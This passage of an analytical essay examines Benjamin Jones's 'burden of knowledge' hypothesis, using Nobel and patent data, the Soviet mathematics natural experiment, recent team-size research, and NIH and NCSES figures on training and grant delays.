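where p is the share of the population at that age and x is its average potential for great work. As described earlier, x is the product of L₁, the share of people who have finished their education, and L₂, the potential of those who have. Jones gives L₁ the form of an S-shaped curve:

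L₁(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

Here μ (mu) is the age by which half of a generation has started its active career, and ω (omega) controls how widely starting ages spread. L₂ is a similar curve that falls in later life. Both curves can shift steadily from year to year, and Jones estimated the shifts that make the ages in his data most probable. Any rise in those ages that the census figures can't explain must then appear as a shift in one or both curves.

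Jones finds that the whole shift came from a later start to active careers (L₁), which he estimates at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. The curve for productivity later in life did not move noticeably. This counts against explanations based on better health or a growing value of experience, since those should have made older people more productive. In his estimates using scientists and engineers as the population, 94% of a generation had started by age 30 in 1900, and 33% in 2000. The age of greatest potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40.

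Later career starts account for about 60% of the eight-year rise in the average age at achievement among Americans, and an older population for about 40%. When Jones kept the population as it was in 1950 and let careers start later, the average age rose by about five years. It rose by about three when he kept potential at its 1950 level and let the population age. Most of the effect of ageing came in the first two-thirds of the century, before the baby-boom generation made the workforce younger again.

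The data support a later start more firmly than they support any particular length of delay. For the general population, the estimated delay of 7.8 years has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 years. The census sample for 1900 includes only 56 scientists and engineers, although the results change little when Jones uses all workers or the whole population. When he includes 738 laureates and inventors from all countries, and uses the American population as a stand-in for theirs, the starting age rises from about 26 to 31, a delay of 5.3 years.

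### Whether prize committees created the trend

Nobel committees may have come to reward a lifetime's work more than a single discovery. If so, the average laureate would be older at the time of the achievement even if scientists developed exactly as before. Jones can check this against the inventors in his data, who come from almanacs that list notable advances by year rather than honouring careers. The trends in the two groups are similar, and only 7% of the people in his data appear in both.

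The check is useful but not very strong. When he fits the model to only the 127 American-born inventors from the almanacs, careers start an estimated 8.9 years later over the century, with a standard error of 5.2. A trend that large could arise by chance about 9% of the time. For the 181 American laureates, the estimate is 10.3 years and the evidence is stronger. The two estimates are similar, but the almanac inventors, who avoid the committee problem, can't establish the delay on their own.

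A better argument against the objection is that L₂ did not rise. A growing preference for lifetime achievement should have raised it by adding great work by people in their 50s and 60s. Long waits for the prize should not support the objection either, because the prize normally goes only to living people, and a scientist who did the work at 30 is more likely to survive a 30-year wait than one who did it at 55. If waits have grown, they would have lowered laureates' average age at the time of their achievements.

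Slow recognition does limit what we can learn from the Nobel data about recent decades. The data end with the 2003 prizes, and the latest achievement included dates from 1998. For the final years, they include only work that committees recognised quickly. The estimate for 2000 is therefore the end of a straight line fitted to a century of data, with little recent evidence to support it.

### Longer education among laureates

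If training causes the delay, laureates should have finished their education later too. The age at which they earned their highest degree rose by about four years per century, half the estimated delay in starting careers. Jones suggests that postdoctoral positions and learning on the job might account for some of the rest, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the two figures may not really differ.

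Within physics, chemistry and medicine, age at doctorate and age at achievement also rise and fall together. Both ages rose steadily except in physics, where they fell early in the century, around the time of quantum mechanics. The pattern is less clear in economics, which has only 53 laureates. Three of them, Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone, received doctorates at 38, 41 and 44, years after they had begun successful research. Still, 32% of the future laureates who finished their degrees before 1950 did so by about 25, compared with 7% of those who finished in 1950 or later.

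People might also study longer because they expect to live longer. Jones treats the decision as a choice of E, the years of education, by a researcher who wants to contribute as much as possible over her life. Let f(E) be how productive that education makes her, g(E) her natural ability at the age when she stops studying, and G(E) all the ability she still has ahead of her. She should stop when

f′(E) × G(E) = f(E) × g(E)

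The left side is what another year of study adds to the rest of her career, and the right side is the work she gives up during that year. A longer life raises G(E) and makes more study worthwhile. But in 1900 a white American boy of ten could already expect to live past 60, and people have only modest potential for great work after that age, so extra years of life add little to G(E). Longer lives also can't explain why physicists, unlike other scientists, became younger for a while. If the frontier has moved further away, she needs more education to reach the same f(E), so the best E rises.

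### The world wars as a natural experiment

Long training and late achievement might be correlated only because some people are slow at everything. The ideal test of whether training itself delays achievement would interrupt training for some people at random, and the world wars came close to doing this. Jones compared laureates who had finished their undergraduate degree but not their graduate degree when a war began, in 1914 or 1939, with the other laureates. He reasoned that everyone passes through this stage, so those who were in it when a war began should be much like the rest.

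The 66 people between degrees in 1939 received their highest degree about two years later than otherwise expected, and the interval between their degrees was 2.8 years longer. They also did their great work 2.3 to 2.7 years later. The First World War delayed the degree by about two years as well, but the estimated delay in achievement was only 0.3 to 0.4 years. That estimate is based on 10 people, and its margin of error runs from about five years earlier to nearly six years later, so it is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the 1939 result. Jones also found that people who were between 20 and 25 during either war were much less likely to produce great work between 25 and 30, after the war was over.

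He takes this to mean that people had to make up the training they missed. But the people caught by a war would have had longer intervals between degrees than average even in peacetime, because someone who spends six years between degrees is twice as likely to be between them in 1939 as someone who spends three. If intervals averaged four years with a standard deviation of two, this alone would make theirs about a year longer than average, so a delay of 2.8 years would be closer to two. The data also include only people who went on to win a Nobel Prize, so they leave out anyone who gave up science because of the war.

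Even a clean result would show only that scientists could not skip the years between degrees, perhaps because they needed the knowledge or because universities would not hire them without the doctorate. It would not show that the amount to learn had grown, which the argument also requires. The wars did not cause the century's trend, since the rise in ages is essentially the same after Jones allows for them.

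### The cost in lifetime output

Using the general population as the base, Jones estimates that the age by which half of a generation has begun its productive period rose from 24 in 1900 to about 32 in 2000, while the decline in later life stayed centred on 45 or 46. The productive period therefore shrank from about 21 years to about 14. Allowing for the spread around these averages, Jones estimates that lifetime innovation potential fell by 30%.

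The figure holds only if nothing else changed. The model compares people of different ages in the same year, so it can't capture anything that makes all of them more or less productive. If better instruments had doubled everyone's output, lifetime output would have risen despite the later start. The figure also covers only the potential for great achievements, and routine research may follow a different pattern.

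Jones compares this loss with a larger fall in output per researcher. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of American knowledge-producing workers grew about 19-fold while productivity grew about sixfold, so each worker added about 32% as much to productivity as in 1900, a 68% decline. He attributes nearly half of the decline to later starts, since 30 points is nearly half of 68. But because the causes multiply, a 30% loss from later starts leaves 70%, and other causes must cut that by more than half to reach 32%. Later starts are therefore the smaller part of the explanation.

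The years lost to training may be especially important if people do their most original work when young. Kaltenberg and colleagues compared patents by the same lone inventor at different ages. Inventors patented most often in their early 40s, but their patents from their early 20s received about 50% more citations from later patents than those from age 41, relative to other patents of the same year and technology. Their patents from their late 50s received about half as many as those from age 41. The few people who patent in their early 20s may be unusually capable, although comparing inventors only with themselves removes some of that problem. People who spend those years in training may still have the same ideas later, so training may only delay their contributions.

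## Evidence on specialization and team size

Jones's model predicts that as the burden of knowledge grows, researchers will train longer, specialize more, and work in larger teams. Team size is easy to measure, but teams can grow for many other reasons. Specialization is therefore the better test of the model, though it is harder to measure.

### Teams and field switching among inventors

The average US patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, an increase of 35%. Jones found that teams grew in all 36 technologies he compared, and that they grew whether a company, a government or someone else owned the patent. So the trend can't be due only to a shift in patenting toward technologies that always had large teams.

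Jones measured specialization by how often inventors switched between the patent office's 414 technological classes from one patent to the next. Inventors with narrow expertise should find it harder to switch. He counted only inventors who worked alone, because a chemist who joins a team of electrical engineers can appear on an electronics patent without learning electronics.

Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch classes between consecutive patents. The probability fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which implies that they switched roughly half the time. It fell in 34 of the 36 technologies, though the fall is statistically significant in only 20.

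A simple count of field switches would have exaggerated the decline. The data end in 1999, so someone who patented in 1976 had more than twenty years to patent again, while someone who patented in 1996 had three. Inventors switch fields more often after a long gap, perhaps because they need time to learn the new field, so later inventors would look more specialized even if switching had not become less common. Jones therefore kept only pairs of patents whose applications came within three years of each other, and which the patent office granted within three years of application. This makes the years comparable but ends the series in 1993. It also excludes anyone who spent five years retraining between patents, so the result describes only inventors who patent again quickly.

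As teams grew, fewer inventors patented alone, and the kind of person who did may also have changed. In Jones's model, the broadest people need colleagues least, so those still working alone would be unusually broad, and the true narrowing would be larger than 6%. But if the remaining solo inventors were mostly people refining one product at home, the group would look narrower even if no individual had changed. The patent records don't show which happened.

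### Deep technologies and large teams

Jones also tested whether teams are larger where there is more to know, again measuring depth by the logarithm of the number of patents in the citation tree. If a patent cites two others and each of those cites three more, the tree contains eight patents. Because the measure is logarithmic, going from 8 patents to 80 adds as much depth as going from 80 to 800. One justification for using the logarithm is that distant ancestors probably matter less to an inventor than recent ones. The tree is a rough measure because patent examiners add many of the citations, and an inventor may never have studied the patents that examiners cite.

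Patents with larger citation trees have larger teams, and the relationship gets steeper as trees grow. Among patents with very deep trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size goes with about one more inventor. Jones found that larger teams cite fewer patents directly, which is evidence against the explanation that their trees are larger simply because each member knows of different patents to cite. The relationship strengthens when he controls for the number of direct citations. Solo inventors were also less likely to change technology class after a patent with a large tree.

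Average team size ranges from 1.41 for amusement device patents to 2.91 for drug patents, although inventors in the two technologies start at nearly the same age. Drug research also needs expensive laboratories, so depth of knowledge is not the only difference between them. But the link between the size of a patent's citation tree and the size of its team also appears among patents in the same technology, where equipment should vary less.

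### Why scientists work in larger teams

Scientists' teams have grown too. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, cite a 2007 count by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi that covers the second half of the twentieth century for most fields. Teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 social sciences and 24 of 27 fields of the arts and humanities. In mathematics, where people often worked alone, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, which covers 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities, finds that the number of authors per paper rose by 50% between 1981 and 1999.

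A trend this general fits the burden of knowledge, but it also fits several other explanations.

**Costly equipment** is the most obvious explanation for larger teams. Particle accelerators are too expensive for each group of physicists to buy its own, so groups share them and publish together. Agrawal and colleagues note that team size grew fastest in physics and astronomy in the 1980s and 1990s, while mathematics was near the bottom. But equipment can't explain why teams grew at all in mathematics, or much of the change in the social sciences, where teams wrote about a sixth of papers in the mid-1950s and about half in 2000.

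**Easier communication** is a more serious rival explanation. Email and cheaper travel make it easier to work with someone far away. Jones's model leaves this out because it assumes there are no obstacles to forming a team. If there are, reducing them could increase both specialization and team size, since someone who can easily find a colleague has less reason to learn a second area herself. Greater specialization and larger teams therefore don't by themselves show that there is more to know. But easier communication gives people no reason to start their careers later, so the evidence on age helps to distinguish the two explanations.

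**Authorship customs** may also have changed. Scientists now list as co-authors some of the people they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements, particularly in laboratory sciences. This increases the number of names on a paper without changing how anyone works. It should have less effect on patents, because the law defines who counts as an inventor.

Career incentives could also make teams larger. If universities demand more publications for promotion, a researcher may prefer four joint projects to one of her own, because a single failure then does less harm to her career. There are also more researchers to work with, but Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi estimated that this explains at most about 9% of the growth in team size in science and engineering.

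### Soviet mathematics as a natural experiment

To separate the burden of knowledge from these other causes, economists need an event that suddenly gave people in some fields, but not others, more to learn. Agrawal and colleagues used the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel, publications abroad and contact with foreigners. Around 1990, these restrictions ended and decades of unfamiliar mathematics became available to the rest of the world.

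Agrawal and colleagues quote a May 1990 newspaper interview with the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organized sets become disorganized. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A colleague named Reshetikhin then told him about extensive Soviet research on such questions, which Diaconis called "a whole new world".

The amount of new material varied greatly among subfields. Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in 1984–1989. They compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). The six subfields supplied 133,497 papers published from 1970 to 2010. The researchers excluded every paper with a Soviet author so that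 new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not explain the result.

| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematics strongest | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet mathematics weakest | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, which could be because email or changing customs affected all mathematicians. The effect of Soviet knowledge should appear as a difference in growth. Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so teams grew about 8% more where the Soviets had been strong. A regression that controls for permanent differences between subfields and for yearly changes common to all of them gives the same figure.

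The timing also fits. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, then began to widen, and became statistically significant about eight years later. If mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields had just adopted email faster, the gap should have started to widen in the 1980s.

The 8% figure is the largest of several estimates. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three subfields with all 30 others, the extra growth was about 5%, and it was about 4% when they counted the top five or ten as Soviet-strong. When they used the full ranking from 1 to 33, the estimate was still positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It makes sense that the effect shrinks as the comparison becomes less extreme. But the main estimate depends on only six subfields, and margins of error calculated from so few groups usually make a result look more certain than it is.

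They also looked for signs that mathematicians were using the Soviet work. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, references to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 per paper more in the Soviet-strong subfields than in the comparison subfields, a substantial rise given that the average paper had only 0.3 such references. The increase came mainly from papers with larger teams, which suggests that the mathematicians who drew most on the Soviet work also collaborated more.

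Specialization increased too. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into subfields and finer categories within them, and Agrawal and colleagues counted how many of these categories each author had published in over the previous five years. After 1990 the number fell about 7% more in the Soviet-strong subfields. The extra fall was only about 1% when they followed the same individuals over time, so most of the difference came from changes in who was publishing rather than from established mathematicians narrowing their work. Among people five years past their first publication, the extra fall was 6%, which fits Jones's assumption that people choose their breadth when they train.

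Agrawal and colleagues calculate that Soviet knowledge explains 24% of the growth in team size in the Soviet-strong subfields (8% out of 33%). They do not call this a minimum because the calculation makes too many assumptions. The share could be smaller in sciences that depend on expensive equipment. It could also be smaller when knowledge accumulates gradually, as it ordinarily does, because students have time to learn more of it before they start their careers. A mathematician who already had a career in 1990 could not go back and train longer, so finding a co-author may have been her only quick way to use the Soviet knowledge.

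The Soviet work gave mathematicians new opportunities as well as more to learn. In Jones's model, better opportunities attract people to a field without making its teams larger, so the growth in teams would have to come from the greater depth of knowledge. But mathematicians may have formed larger teams to exploit the new results before their competitors did.

### Competition from Soviet immigrants

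Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of whom settled in the United States. American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work then became less productive. They were less likely to write outstanding papers, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics grew much.

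Competition is a rival explanation for the larger teams. Mathematicians who faced more of it for jobs and journal space may have collaborated to publish more often and spread their risks. Removing papers with Soviet authors doesn't rule this out, because two Americans could have teamed up in response to the newcomers. The timing doesn't rule it out either, because the main wave of immigrants arrived after 1992, early enough to explain a gap that became significant around 1998.

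Agrawal and colleagues therefore studied Japan, which ranks among the ten strongest countries in mathematics and had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams grew about 7% more in the Soviet-strong subfields than in the Soviet-weak ones. The difference was about 10% in Japanese journals without an international impact ranking, which foreign mathematicians had less reason to publish in. The effect also holds across the full ranking of 33 subfields, unlike in the worldwide data.

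The check has a weakness, since a Japanese journal can publish authors from anywhere. Mathematicians in Japan also competed with Soviet authors for space in international journals, though not for jobs at home. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis give stronger evidence in the published version of the research, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). They find the effect in countries outside the United States and no correlation between its size in a country and the number of Soviet scholars living there. If competition for jobs were the main cause, teams should have grown most where the most immigrants settled.

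Borjas and Doran's results are not necessarily evidence against the burden of knowledge. In Jones's model, crowding and narrower expertise each reduce the number of ideas a person has, and American mathematicians probably experienced both. Teams grew in places with few immigrants, which suggests that knowledge alone had some effect. The fall in American productivity may have come mostly from crowding.

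### Specialists and generalists

If the Soviet material made it harder to keep up with several areas at once, people who already specialized should have had an advantage. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this with 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians who had published at least four papers in the 1980s. Specialists were those who had published in only one of the 33 subfields, and generalists were the 10% whose papers were most spread out across subfields. An even split between two subfields was just about enough to qualify as a generalist.

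They then compared what each group published before and after the collapse, in areas the Soviet work changed greatly (fast areas) and in areas it changed less (slow areas). The table combines their estimates. It sets the change in output among generalists in slow areas at 100, so a value of 92 means a group's output ended up 8% lower than if it had followed the same trend. The last column counts each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received.

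| Group | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists in slow areas | 100 | 100 |
| Specialists in slow areas | 92 | 78 |
| Generalists in fast areas | 77 | 63 |
| Specialists in fast areas | 97 | 90 |

Specialists did better than generalists in areas that were changing quickly and worse in areas that were changing slowly. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that generalists succeed when change is slow because they can bring in ideas from elsewhere, while specialists recognise sooner what a new result makes possible. Because this explanation depends on the pace of change rather than the total amount of knowledge, generalists might still do better in a deep field that changes slowly.

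The largest change is the decline of generalists in fast areas. Specialists in fast areas published about 5% more papers than specialists in slow areas, a difference that could be due to chance, but their citation-weighted output was a statistically significant 16% higher. Generalists in fast areas also had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas, relative to their earlier numbers, while specialists in fast areas had 18% more than specialists in slow areas. These results also hold among Japanese mathematicians.

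The success of specialists in fast-moving areas is hard to reconcile with Borjas and Doran's finding that Americans whose interests were close to those of the Soviets did worse. Specialists in subfields where the Soviets were strong should have had the closest interests of all. The results may differ because Borjas and Doran studied Americans, who competed directly with many of the immigrants, while Teodoridis and colleagues included mathematicians from around the world.

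This evidence would favour mastering one area over surveying several in a field that changes as quickly as alignment research. But everyone in the sample had already published at least four papers, so although the results show which established researchers benefited when a field sped up, they don't show how much a newcomer needs to know before she can contribute.

### Papers and authors since 2010

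The mathematics data end in 2010. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, a preprint posted in September 2026, uses 47,959 articles published from 2010 to 2025, with about 500 chosen at random per year from each of six fields: arts and humanities, computer science, engineering, medicine, physics and astronomy, and social sciences. In its model, team size grew by an average of 37% across the six fields from 2010 to 2022. The average engineering team grew from 2.34 authors in 2010–2014 to 4.00 in 2023–2025, and the average medical team grew from 4.19 to 5.87.

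The preprint measures a paper's breadth using the topics assigned to it by OpenAlex, a public database of research. The distance between two topics is 0 if they are identical, 1/3 if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field, and 1 if they come from different fields. The paper's score is the average distance between its topics, weighted by how strongly each applies and counting each topic's zero distance from itself. A paper divided equally among three topics scores 0.22 if they share a subfield and 0.67 if they come from three different fields.

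Papers became narrower by 0.014 on this scale between 2010 and 2022. Part of this narrowing may come from larger teams writing more focused papers. In engineering, reweighting the 2023–2025 papers to match the 2010–2014 mix of team sizes reduces the narrowing between the two periods from 0.059 to 0.037. Computer science hardly changed, and arts and humanities became slightly broader. When the preprint treats the six fields as a sample of all fields, the average narrowing is no longer distinguishable from zero.

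To study individuals, the preprint picks one author at random from each of a set of papers and examines that person's publications from the previous five years. The 1,316 authors with usable records show no sign of narrowing. Their breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.046). The preprint treats any change smaller than 0.05 as practically no change, a threshold chosen after the main tests were settled. By that standard, the narrowing of papers from 2010 to 2022 would also count as no change, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

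Jones's model doesn't easily explain why teams would grow without individuals becoming narrower, and cheaper communication or changing authorship customs could be part of the reason. But the preprint measures how far apart a person's topics are, while breadth in the model is the share of an area's knowledge that the person has mastered. Someone who published on the same three topics in 2010 and 2022 would have the same score in both years, even if each topic had doubled in size and she knew half as large a share of it.

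The preprint also examines whether research changed after 2022, when generative AI tools came into wide use. It fits a trend to each field's earlier papers and compares the forecast with papers from 2023–2025. Papers were narrower than forecast in four fields and broader in two, and the average difference could easily be due to chance. Across 83 subfields, topic breadth and team size changed no differently in those with more AI research before 2019. Individual authors were 0.033 broader in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, but the difference falls by about half and is no longer significant when the preprint counts only each person's last ten works. Some of the apparent broadening may therefore come from people publishing more.

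These comparisons can't isolate the effect of AI tools, because the preprint has no data on who used them, and three years may be too short for a change in training to appear in publications. OpenAlex also assigns topics with an automated model, which can make mistakes. The most important limitation for the burden of knowledge hypothesis is that the preprint includes only researchers with at least three earlier publications spanning two years. That excludes most people who are just starting out, whose training the hypothesis is about. If new doctoral students were more narrowly specialized than their predecessors, this wouldn't affect the preprint's figures for individuals until those students had published several papers.

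## Delays caused by jobs, grants and credentials

Scientists can become independent later than their predecessors did even if they have no more to learn. A university may have no permanent post for a researcher who is ready for one, or a grant panel may want more results before it funds her. She may also stay in training because employers treat the extra years as a sign of ability. Any of these would raise the age at which she becomes independent, so a rise in that age doesn't by itself show that reaching the research frontier takes more learning than it used to.

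### The queue for permanent posts

Suppose a field has 1,000 permanent posts, each held for 30 years, so about 33 become vacant each year. If 50 new doctorate holders want them each year, the queue grows by 17 people a year, and after six years about 100 are waiting, which is three years' worth of vacancies. Newcomers then start three years later than before, although the field is no harder to learn. If professors begin to stay for 40 years, vacancies eventually fall to 25 a year and the queue grows faster, until enough people give up.

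Scientists often hold one temporary post after another while they wait for a permanent one. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* describes a similar situation in American biomedicine, where the number of people with advanced degrees grew faster than the number of faculty posts, and universities expanded as if research money would keep increasing. When the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped growing quickly, researchers wanted far more money than was available.

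Professors also stay longer, because American universities have been unable to make them retire at a set age since 1994. In *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, Antman, Gorelik and colleagues (2021) studied cancer researchers who applied for an R01, NIH's main grant for individual investigators. Between 1990 and 2016, the number of applicants aged 65 to 69 rose eightfold, while the number under 35 fell by about two-thirds. Among people with PhDs, the median time from doctorate to first R01 rose from 6 years to 12, although age at doctorate rose only slightly.

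About two-thirds of that increase came before the first application, during postdoctoral work, job hunting and setting up a laboratory. Antman and colleagues had no separate data on these stages, so they can't separate time spent waiting from time spent learning. A scientist who takes a second postdoctoral position because she can't find a permanent job may also learn a technique she needs. The other third, about two years, came between the first application and the first award, and is easier to attribute to the grant system.

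Recent changes in the job market give better evidence that people wait. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new American doctorate holders with definite plans who were taking postdoctoral positions rose by 7 percentage points in biology and 8 in the physical sciences, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Among those taking other jobs, the share going into industry fell in both fields. What biologists need to learn can't have changed that much in a year, so some of them probably took postdocs for lack of a better offer.

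Over a longer period, more people seem to have stopped waiting for academic jobs. Among new doctorate holders taking American jobs other than postdoctoral ones, the share going to academia fell from 56% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. In mathematics and statistics, it fell from 73% to 39%. The share going to postdoctoral positions also fell over the same period in biology and the physical sciences, though it rose in the health and social sciences. Better pay in industry could have produced the same pattern even if academic posts had been plentiful.

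### Grant panels and the track record

According to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, a biomedical researcher at most American universities needs a large multi-year grant to establish a laboratory, and many institutions require one for tenure. Reviewers have to judge whether an applicant can carry out her project, and the best evidence is that she has already done something similar. She may need years to build that record, which is harder without a grant.

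Antman and colleagues found no significant difference in funding rates between age groups in any of the four years they checked, which counts against a simple bias toward older applicants. But researchers who expect to be rejected may wait to apply until they have more results, and a comparison of applicants would miss this delay. Experience also matters more than age in the latest figures from NIH (2026). The table covers people who applied for new R01s or similar grants in fiscal year 2025. Reviewers discuss only some of the applications, and the last column shows how many of the people whose applications were discussed won a grant.

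| Applicants | Number | Reached discussion | Funded | Funded, of those discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major NIH grant yet, within 10 years of finishing training | 6,065 | 62% | 19% | 30% |
| No major NIH grant yet, more than 10 years after training | 7,639 | 52% | 10% | 19% |
| Previous grant holders about to run out of NIH money | 8,740 | 61% | 17% | 28% |
| Previous grant holders with continuing NIH money | 12,770 | 69% | 20% | 28% |

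Newcomers within ten years of their training had their applications discussed less often than established researchers, but their discussed applications did slightly better, probably because NIH gives these newcomers priority. Newcomers past the ten-year limit succeeded half as often as established researchers. Reviewers may have marked them down for a thin record, but their projects may also have been weaker, because the strongest people in their generation had mostly won a grant already.

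A shortage of grant money can delay a researcher's independence even if she has no more to learn than those who won grants two years earlier. The share of early newcomers who won a grant fell from 30% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. NIH attributes part of the fall in awards to a new requirement to pay for many grants in full at the start, which left less money for other grants.

### Time to degree and age at first grant today

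The two official measures of delay are no longer rising overall. The figures below are median times to degree, in years, from NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

| Field | 1974 | 1994 | 2014 | 2024 | Since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Flat |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | Flat |
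| Computer and information sciences | no figure | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | Falling |
| Engineering | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Flat |
| Mathematics and statistics | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 | Falling slightly |
| Physical sciences | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | Flat |
| Social sciences | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 8.8 | Flat |
| Humanities and arts | 8.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 | Rising |

In science and engineering as a whole, time to degree rose by 1.3 years between 1974 and 1994, then fell by most of that amount. The survey changed its classification of fields in 2021, so small differences between 2014 and 2024 may not mean much.

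Doctorates have become shorter since 1994, which fits poorly with the burden of knowledge hypothesis, because in Jones's model each generation should study longer than the last. Training might have moved from the doctorate to the postdoctoral years, but the share of biologists and physical scientists who take postdoctoral positions is lower than in 2004. Jones's data on inventors and laureates end around 1999, so they cover little of the period in which doctorates became shorter.

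Within science and engineering, time in the doctoral programme itself varies little between fields, from 5.0 years in the health and agricultural sciences to 6.0 in the social sciences. In the humanities and arts it is 6.8 years. Jones's model predicts that people in deep and shallow fields will train for about the same time. But a customary degree length would produce the same pattern, so the similarity doesn't favour either explanation.

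The age at which scientists receive their first major grant rose for decades before levelling off. Scientists with PhDs received their first NIH grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*. *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020* gives averages of 42.4 for 2011 and 42.5 for 2020. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives an average of 42.1 for fiscal year 2025 and a median of 41 for every year from 2021. For all investigators, including physicians, the median in 2025 was 42. NIH has changed its definition of a first-time investigator, so the early and late figures are not exactly comparable.

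Some models that extended the earlier trend predicted that the average age of new grant holders would reach 48 or even 54 by 2016. Instead it levelled off, and that year's average was 42.6 for PhDs and about 45 for physicians. Antman and colleagues partly credit the NIH's 2009 policy of favouring early applicants, although in their data the time from doctorate to first grant had started to stabilise in 2005. Scientists who gave up before winning a grant would also have kept the average down, because it includes only grant winners.

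Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, argue that scientists get funding later because there is more to learn. They call increasing specialization "very likely" a cause, but they don't test this. They report that the share of NIH grant holders aged 36 or under fell from nearly 18% in 1980 to about 3% in 2010. That share would fall even if young people won grants as early as ever, because older researchers now stay in the field much longer. The rise in the age at first grant is better evidence of a delay, but a longer wait for grants could explain it just as well as a greater amount to learn.

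### Training as a signal of ability

Longer training can improve a scientist's prospects without teaching her anything. Suppose a hiring committee can't observe ability directly, but able people find an extra year of research easier. A strong candidate then gains by staying another year if weaker candidates don't. If they stay too, she loses the advantage and everyone starts a year later.

Jones considers a version of this explanation in which research has become more expensive. Scientists then depend more on grants, and a longer doctorate or apprenticeship helps them build the reputation they need to win them. He replies that Nobel laureates in economics also did their great work at increasingly late ages, though they rarely needed large grants. He accepts that signalling may play some part but objects to it as a general explanation.

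The reply answers the version he describes, since the cost of laboratories can't explain a trend among people who don't use them. But economists also compete for university posts, tenure and space in journals, and long training may impress a hiring committee whether or not the candidate needs equipment. Jones's data include too few economics laureates to settle the matter. His ordinary inventors seem a better test because companies, where grants and tenure matter less, owned most of their patents. Their age at first patent rose too, at least until 1999. But companies may still use degrees to judge applicants.

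### What longer training and narrower expertise imply

Jones's stronger argument rests on the two trends he found among inventors, longer training and narrower expertise. In its simplest form, the years of training (E) equal breadth times depth (b × D), so

D = E / b

If people train for longer (a larger E) and still become more specialized (a smaller b), then D must have increased. For example, if one generation trains for 8 years and masters 0.5 of its area, D is 8/0.5, or 16. If the next trains for 10 years and masters only 0.4 of the area, D is 10/0.4, or 25.

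The formula assumes that people spend all of E learning. The table keeps the second generation's 10 years of training and breadth of 0.4, but varies how much of those years they spend learning.

| Years of learning | Years of waiting or signalling | Breadth b | Implied depth D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 16 |

In the middle row, researchers learn nothing in the extra two years, but depth rises from 16 to 20 because the same 8 years of learning now cover a smaller share of the area. Jones's argument therefore still holds if institutions only add years of waiting.

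The last row shows how the argument could fail. Depth is still 16, but people learn less than their predecessors did and spend 3.6 years waiting. This could happen if institutions also make people narrower. A researcher on a short contract who must publish quickly to get the next job may stay with one topic, because she would go months without a paper each time she switched. Someone looking only at her age and publications would see long training and narrow expertise, as Jones predicts.

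Jones also measures breadth indirectly, through field switching and team size. A general change in hiring is less likely to explain the results of the study of Soviet mathematics described earlier, because it should have affected all areas of mathematics, while specialization increased most where there was suddenly more to learn. But that study concerns specialization and collaboration, and doesn't show that newcomers trained for longer.

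### How to tell the causes apart

It would be useful to compare the age at which people write their first paper as lead author with the age at which they get a permanent post or a grant. If the queue for posts and grants causes the delay, the first paper should come at about the same age as it used to, and only the post or grant should come later. If people need longer to learn, the first paper should come later too. The comparison works only for papers based on the newcomer's own idea.

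A sudden increase in funding or posts could also serve as a test, since it shortens the wait for them without changing what people need to know. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, but Antman and colleagues found that the number of National Cancer Institute grant holders aged 45 to 64 rose dramatically while the share of younger ones shrank. They concluded that the money had mainly helped people who already had independent positions. The doubling was therefore a poor test of how well newcomers would have done if they had started sooner.

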